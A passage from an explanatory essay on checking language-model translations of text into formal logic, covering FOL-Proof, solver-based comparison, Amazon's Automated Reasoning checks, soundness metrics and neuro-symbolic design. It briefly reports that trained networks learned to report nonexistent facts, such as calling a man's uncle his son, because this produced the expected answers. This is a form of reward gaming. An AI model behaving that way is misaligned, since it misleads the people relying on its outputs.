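Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's classifications by hand and found that it had missed a subtle error in six. It had also wrongly flagged formulas that were logically equivalent to the correct ones. Their finding of no systematic gaming therefore applies only to errors they could detect, and only to two models, both from 2025.

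### Translating back and comparing translations

One common check is to have a language model translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the source. This could well expose the error in the formula about Max, since "a design that Max adores" differs from "a design by Max". But translating back can also hide an error. Suppose a model translates "Every student passed some exam" into a formula that means all the students passed the same exam. If it then translates that formula back into English as "Every student passed some exam", the two texts match.

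Back-translation can also reject correct formulas. Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, tested several checks on LongFaithCheck, a set of 2,000 English sentences with formulas. Half the formulas are correct, and each of the others contains a single deliberate error. A strict check translated each formula into English and back into logic, then tested whether the result was equivalent to the original. It caught 98.8% of the wrong formulas but accepted only 0.9% of the correct ones. Clark and Katz also asked three models directly whether each formula was right. The best model accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but caught only half of the wrong ones. The models were small (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Phi-3.5-mini), so these results are weak evidence of how the best current models would do.

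Another check compares several translations of the same text. Models from different families tend to make different errors, according to Brunello and colleagues, so a disagreement can reveal a mistake. They also describe a method by Ryu and colleagues that uses a solver to make the disagreement concrete. If two formulas aren't equivalent, the solver finds a situation in which one is true and the other false, and a language model decides which formula fits the text. For the two readings of the sentence about exams, such a situation might be:

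- Ann and Ben are the only students.
- Ann passed only logic, and Ben passed only algebra.

The formula that doesn't require a shared exam is true here, and the one that does is false. A person who knows no logic could say whether "Every student passed some exam" is true in this case.

The comparison misses any mistake that all the translations share, as might happen if every model reads "some" literally when the speaker meant "not all". Translations can also disagree when none is mistaken, as with the sentence about exams, where both readings are legitimate. Clark and Katz cite an audit that found more than one legitimate reading for up to 48% of the sentences in collections of this kind. The formulas also need a common vocabulary, or the solver will find differences that come only from the choice of symbols, such as `Passed` in one formula and `PassedSomeExam` in another.

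### Deriving formulas by fixed rules

FOL-Proof, the system that Clark and Katz built, avoids asking a language model for the verdict. It starts from the sentence and derives formulas of its own, in four steps:

1. The English Resource Grammar, a large grammar of English that linguists wrote by hand, produces the possible analyses of the sentence.
2. A second program works out the possible orders of "every", "some", "not" and similar words.
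3. Fixed rules turn each result into a first-order formula.
4. Z3 tests whether any of these formulas is equivalent to the one from the language model.

FOL-Proof certifies the model's formula if it finds a match. It rejects the formula only if it has searched all the analyses it can handle and none matches. If the search is incomplete or the grammar cannot analyze the sentence, it abstains.

FOL-Proof classified all 2,000 formulas in LongFaithCheck correctly. Clark and Katz also used it to filter problems from three reasoning benchmarks, letting a solver answer only when FOL-Proof had certified every premise and the question. All the resulting answers were right. However, one uncertified sentence blocks a whole problem, so the system answered 26% of the questions in ProofWriter, 57% in PrOntoQA and 70% in RuleTaker, a similar benchmark of facts and rules.

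These results depend on simple, regular English. Clark and Katz used a language model to help prepare rules about each benchmark's naming conventions and sentence patterns, and they tested the rules partly on cases from that benchmark. The scores show that the method works where the grammar and these conventions fit the text. A long contract clause can have thousands of analyses, and nobody has shown that the method would certify many of them.

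A certificate can also cover a reading that speakers would not ordinarily intend. Sentences like "Some student is not tired" have a grammatical analysis in which "not" applies to the whole sentence, so FOL-Proof certified formulas meaning that *no* student is tired. This happened with five of the formulas that language models wrote for LongFaithCheck. Clark and Katz suggest that accuracy would be 100% if these counted as genuine ambiguity, but that is too generous, since they accept that speakers would not ordinarily intend the "no student" reading.

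FOL-Proof can also reject good translations. It requires predicates to correspond one to one with those the grammar finds, so it would probably reject `PassedSomeExam`, even though that formula is adequate for some texts. It would also reject a formula that adds "not all" to "some", because the addition comes from the speaker's intentions, not the grammar.

It also checks sentences one at a time and does not recognize synonyms. For the contract about the purpose of disclosure, it could at best certify the passage and the hypothesis separately. The assumption that connects them would still be missing, and the solver would return "neutral".

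A rejected formula can go back to the language model for repair. In a test with 500 rejected formulas and up to three attempts each, the model produced a certified formula in 4.8% of cases when it was simply asked to try again. Giving it a short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%. Showing it formulas that the grammar had derived raised it to 62.6%, but then the model could succeed by copying one of them.

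### Putting the solver's result into words

The solver's output needs a translation too. To test whether a conclusion follows, a solver such as Z3 can look for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If there is none, it returns "unsatisfiable", which means the conclusion follows. A language model that misreads "unsatisfiable" as "no" will tell the user that the conclusion doesn't follow.

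Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, measured how often this step goes wrong. They gave five open models a logical formula and a solver's verdict that they had verified independently, and asked each model to report the conclusion. With neutral prompts, four models never reversed the verdict, and Llama 3.1 8B reversed it in 4 of 240 cases. Reversals were far more common when misleading text appeared alongside the verdict. In many of these cases, the model quoted the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion.

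Their remedy is to have a few lines of ordinary code, instead of the language model, turn the verdict into the answer. For yes-or-no questions, this eliminates the error, provided the code matches the question.

The test was easy because the formulas had at most ten variables and the verdict was always one of two words. An explanation can go wrong in more ways, such as by presenting the kettle's missing clearance record as an established fact. Fixed phrases like s(CASP)'s "there is no evidence that" can also help prevent this.

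## What can a hybrid system guarantee, and how should it divide the work?

If every step of a hybrid system works correctly, the user can rely on the conclusion being true whenever the premises and listed assumptions are true under the stated meanings of their symbols. In the refund case, the premises are the shop's policy and records, the assumptions include the completeness of the records, and the stated meanings specify whether `days` counts from purchase or from delivery. The solver establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises and assumptions. If the premises contradict each other, they cannot all be true and the guarantee never applies, so a system should look for contradictions before it reports a conclusion.

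An answer can pass a logic check and still be false. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) presents a system that tests whether the diagnosis in an AI-written radiology report follows from the findings in the same report, given medical rules that clinicians have audited. If the model reports fluid around a lung when the scan shows none, a diagnosis based on that fluid can pass the check and still be wrong.

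A derivation also doesn't show how the language model reached its answer. *VERICOT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2026) checks a model's written reasoning one step at a time. If a step doesn't follow from what came before, a language model proposes a further premise, drawn from the source text or from common sense, and a solver tests whether the step now follows. In one example, one step is that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. The system adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The premise is a good reason to accept the step, but the system found it afterwards, so it is no evidence of what produced the step.

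If the solver's result determines the answer, the derivation explains why the system as a whole gave that answer, but not why the language model chose those formulas.

### Dividing the work

The language model can propose formulas and the solver can derive conclusions, but people have to approve the derivation's assumptions. A good design keeps the list of assumptions short and easy to read.

The translator should choose the weakest formal language that can state the problem, because the solver's search is then more likely to end. But if the language is too weak to express a premise, the translator has to change the premise, as when "desk or safe" became two facts in the Prolog program.

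A hybrid system should record each added assumption as a separate premise and note where it came from. When Feng and colleagues tested their system on tax-law questions, 15.2% of the reasoning it checked passed with added premises, but only 0.6% passed without them. A language model acting as judge found only 84% of the common-sense premises for these questions acceptable, so readers have good reason to check them.

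Assumptions about what a speaker meant should be defaults, so that the system can withdraw them when it gets new information. If a premise is missing, the system should return "unknown". Even specialists can confuse a missing premise with a contradiction. For example, Feng and colleagues write that their system would find a contradiction if the reasoning had put Charlie's age at 15 or less. But the premise allows any age up to 18, so it neither supports nor contradicts an age of 15 or less.

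Finally, a small checker should verify the finished proof. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI systems that solve constraint problems, argues that the component that makes the final decision on a solution must be sound, whatever proposed the solution. If a language model makes that decision, soundness becomes probabilistic.

### A confidentiality clause

Wang and colleagues quote a contract clause to show how much real agreements differ from the sentences in logic benchmarks. Under the clause, neither party may "publish, copy, or use the Confidential Information for their sole benefit" without the other party's written approval.

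Suppose two companies, Acorn and Bolt, have agreed to this clause. Bolt sends Acorn a price list, and Acorn copies it for an engineer on their joint project. Acorn's files contain no written approval. Did Acorn breach the clause?

The answer depends partly on how far "for their sole benefit" reaches. If it restricts only "use", Acorn needs approval for any copy. If it restricts all three verbs, Acorn needs approval only for copies that benefit Acorn alone. Simple rules can express either reading, and the program should contain only one of them:

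```
% Reading A: the phrase restricts only "use"
breach(P, D) :- copied(P, D), confidential(D), -approved(P, D).

% Reading B: the phrase restricts all three verbs
breach(P, D) :- copied(P, D), confidential(D), -approved(P, D),
                sole_benefit(P, D).

% Facts
copied(acorn, prices).
confidential(prices).
```

The minus sign is strong negation, so the solver has to derive that Bolt gave no approval. It can't, because an approval may exist outside Acorn's files. The answer is therefore "unknown" under both readings. Somebody could add the assumption that the files contain every approval:

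```
-approved(P, D) :- copied(P, D), not approved(P, D).
```

Under reading A, the answer is now "yes". Under reading B it is still "unknown", because nothing in the program determines whether the copy benefits Acorn alone.

The clause also suggests, without entailing it, that Acorn may copy the list once Bolt approves. This can be a default:

```
may_copy(P, D) :- approved(P, D), not barred(P, D).
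```

If another clause forbids copying price lists at all, the fact `barred(acorn, prices)` withdraws the permission. A human reviewer would have to approve the following:

| What the reviewer approves | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| "For their sole benefit" restricts only "use" | Whether Acorn's purpose matters |
| `copied` covers what Acorn did, such as forwarding a file | Whether the clause applies |
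| The price list is confidential as the contract defines the term | Whether the clause applies |
| Acorn's files contain every written approval | Whether "unknown" becomes "yes" under reading A |
| Approval permits copying unless another clause forbids it | What Acorn may do once Bolt agrees |

A reviewer who can't read the rules can still choose between the readings by deciding whether, in Acorn's case, copying the list for the joint project should count as a breach. Byron Cook, who founded Amazon's automated reasoning group, told Software Engineering Daily (2026) that tools can now find such borderline cases in a formula and describe them in ordinary language.

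If Bolt confirms that it never gave approval, the reviewer can enter `-approved(acorn, prices)` as a fact and drop the assumption about the files. Under reading A, the proof then consists of one rule and three facts, and the checker doesn't have to confirm that any search failed. The reply should state its conditions: "If 'for their sole benefit' restricts only 'use', and Bolt gave no written approval, Acorn breached the clause."

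### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells a system that divides the work in a similar way. Its Automated Reasoning checks test a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (An, Bayless and colleagues) explains that language models first turn the policy into rules and variables, with an English description of each variable. When the chatbot answers a question, language models separately translate the question and answer into logic three times. If all three translations agree, a solver tests whether the answer follows from the rules and what the customer has said.

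Amazon leaves approval of the rules to the company that uses the system. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* tells companies to review the extracted rules, but An and colleagues describe this review as optional. To help reviewers who don't know logic, the system links each rule to the policy statements that support it and can show the rules in structured English.

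An and colleagues tried such a review on Ryanair's refund policy, and it took several hours of work. The policy says that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but not whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight. Whoever settles this decides what the airline owes its customers, so the reviewer needs authority as well as a good understanding of English.

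The same policy denies a refund to passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, then lists exceptions elsewhere. The automatic translation turned the general statement into a rule without exceptions. For a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding, the rules contradicted each other, and the system reported the case as "impossible". That is better than a wrong approval, but a default rule would have let the exception override the general statement.

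The system also gives no verdict when the translations disagree, when the policy has no variables for what the text is about, or when the input is too complex. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that exponents and irrational numbers can cause the last problem. A "valid" result covers only the translated parts of an answer. In one example from the documentation, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" may count as valid if the policy has no variable for fake notes. The system will probably list the fake note as untranslated, but the company's software has to read that list. The checks report results but never block an answer themselves.

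The rules contain no "for all" or "there is", because An and colleagues consider complex quantification rare in policies written for people. But their main example arguably needs it. A senior with $35.40 asks whether there is a way for her to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot says no. With the usual senior discount, she would pay $35.75. But if she buys $15 of park credit for $9, she gets a smaller discount and pays about $35.34 in total. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both wrongly approved the chatbot's answer. Amazon's system reported that the answer could be true or false, depending on whether she uses credit. This is more helpful, but the chatbot's "no" is false, because there is a way for her to get in. To derive that, the formula would have to begin "there is an amount of credit such that".

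### What does "99%" measure?

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024) promised "verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. AWS's technical reference, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningValidFinding*, describes valid claims as "definitively true". The user documentation qualifies these claims by making the result depend on a correct translation. In *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust in AI systems* (Werner, 2026), Cook said the checks can verify accuracy "by up to 99%".

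An and colleagues report more than 99% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions in which the system approved a wrong answer. This differs from soundness in logic. Their test used extracted rules that nobody had reviewed and 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents. Each system judged every answer three times, which gave 1,131 decisions about valid answers and 558 about the others.

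| System | Valid answers approved | Other answers approved | Approvals that were right | "Soundness" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's checks, three translations agree | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% | 99.4% |
| Amazon's checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% | 97.1% |
| LINC | 6.6% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 99.9% |

A system that approved nothing would score 100% for soundness, and one that approved everything would score 67%, because two-thirds of the answers were valid. Amazon's checks approved 179 answers, 10 of them wrongly. An approved answer on this test therefore had about a 1 in 18 chance of being wrong, not 1 in 100.

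An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards a system for withholding approval, and they report the other figures too. They chose it because companies asked how likely a request was to end in a wrong approval. That question is reasonable for a company but matters less to a customer about to rely on an approved answer. The measure also depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If all the answers had been wrong and the system had approved them at the same rate, its "soundness" would have been 98.2%.

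Reviewing the rules seems to help. On 62 test cases about Ryanair's policy, the share of valid answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%, and wrong approvals fell from two to none. But only 18 of the cases should have failed, and the review used about two-thirds of the 62, so this is weak evidence that wrong approvals will stay at zero.

A chatbot can also use the feedback to revise a rejected answer. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%. The system itself decided which answers to approve, so the increase doesn't show how many of the newly approved answers were correct. In another test, after up to ten rounds of revision, the system approved an answer to only one of 14 questions that couldn't be answered from the source documents. Language-model judges approved answers to between 9 and 14 of them.

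*VERAFI* (2025), a system for financial questions, puts similar rules into the language model's prompt as guidance, without a final check. The model may not follow them. When An and colleagues gave their extracted rules to language models acting as judges, the results changed little.

### Limits that Cook concedes

Cook is enthusiastic about these methods, but he told Werner that correct translation remains one of the biggest challenges. Another is getting groups of people to agree on rules and what they mean, which Amazon found difficult even for its own access policies. Laws and building codes often contain contradictions that people notice only when they try to write the rules as formulas. Cook wants people to resolve these contradictions before software acts on the rules.

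Since no tool can settle every problem, Cook accepts tools that sometimes stop without an answer, as long as they find one often enough to be useful in a particular field. Even a successful proof rests on assumptions that somebody chose. People who prove a program correct usually assume, without proving it, that the compiler and processor work.

Cook thinks the methods suit questions with right or wrong answers, such as whether a building needs sprinklers. He finds it harder to see how they would settle whether a poem is good or a remark offensive. Nihill, in *AWS’s Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, reports another of his examples, the barber who shaves all the men in town who don't shave themselves. This is a poor example of a limit. As worded, it has a consistent answer: the barber shaves himself. If he shaves all those men and no one else, a first-order prover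 can easily show that no such barber exists.

### Guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework for guaranteeing what an AI system does in the world. It combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification according to the model. For a requirement such as "do not harm people", somebody has to turn "harm" into a formula. The difficulty is the same as with "for their sole benefit", but a mistake has greater consequences and no contract defines the term.

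In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. The framework already allows for this by defining its guarantee relative to the world model. This makes the claim accurate, but the guarantee then depends on the model and the specification being right, which no proof can show. An AWS scientist writing in Fortune (2025) similarly doubts claims that tools can prove a home furnace won't break.

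The objection is strongest for natural-language claims where people can't agree on what would count as a violation. A narrower requirement, such as "the system never sends customer records outside the company", is easier to state and test, but proving it would not rule out harms that the specification leaves out. Proposals of this kind are therefore most convincing where a narrow specification covers most of what people care about.

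### Do general-purpose models make the solver unnecessary?

Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, argue that AI needs neuro-symbolic designs, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. One reason they give is that neural networks produce probabilities, so they can't guarantee that an output follows a rule. They also argue that neural networks don't easily take in expert knowledge and that language models reason unreliably. The argument about unreliable reasoning has weakened most, because it relies partly on research from 2022, and newer models reason almost perfectly on short logic problems. The argument about guarantees doesn't depend on how well current models score. Belle and Marcus add that neuro-symbolic AI is no "magic bullet" and that formal methods may miss harms nobody can quantify.

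Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, challenge one part of this tradition, training a neural network together with a symbolic program for each task. They instead prompted general-purpose models to extract the symbols and used an ordinary program to reason about them. On two of the four benchmarks they highlight, about family relationships and simple images, the largest models beat a system with specially trained networks. On the other two, the gap narrowed as the models got larger.

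The specially trained networks also learned to report things that weren't there when doing so led the program to the expected answer. One, for example, reported a man's uncle as his son. But Stein and colleagues don't conclude that the program is unnecessary. As problems got longer, Gemini 2.0 Flash stayed accurate when a program did the reasoning but became less accurate when the model reasoned in prose.

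*Position* disputes the more radical view that a good enough language model could check answers by itself, arguing that learned judges approve too many wrong answers to meet its threshold of under 1%. Amazon's figures support this argument, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking approved 8.8% of the answers that weren't valid. But Amazon's own checks approved 1.8% and would also miss the threshold, even though a sound solver derived every verdict. If we count translation errors, both designs are only probabilistically reliable.

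Claude's approvals were also right nearly as often as those of Amazon's checks, and it approved almost four times as many valid answers. A company that wants as many correct approvals as possible might reasonably prefer Claude, while one where a wrong approval would do serious harm might prefer Amazon's system. Cook therefore went too far when he told Werner that neuro-symbolic AI, which his employer sells, is the "only way" to make such systems trustworthy.

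Cook notes that language models now call solvers themselves, and Belle and Marcus count a language model that runs code as neuro-symbolic. General-purpose models have weakened the case for specially trained hybrids and, on short problems, for using a solver to raise accuracy, but they haven't replaced the conditional guarantee. A lawyer who has to defend the answer about Acorn can show the other side a rule, three facts and a chosen reading, any of which they can dispute. A language model's verdict that Acorn is in breach doesn't commit anyone to a particular reading of the clause, even if the model is usually right.
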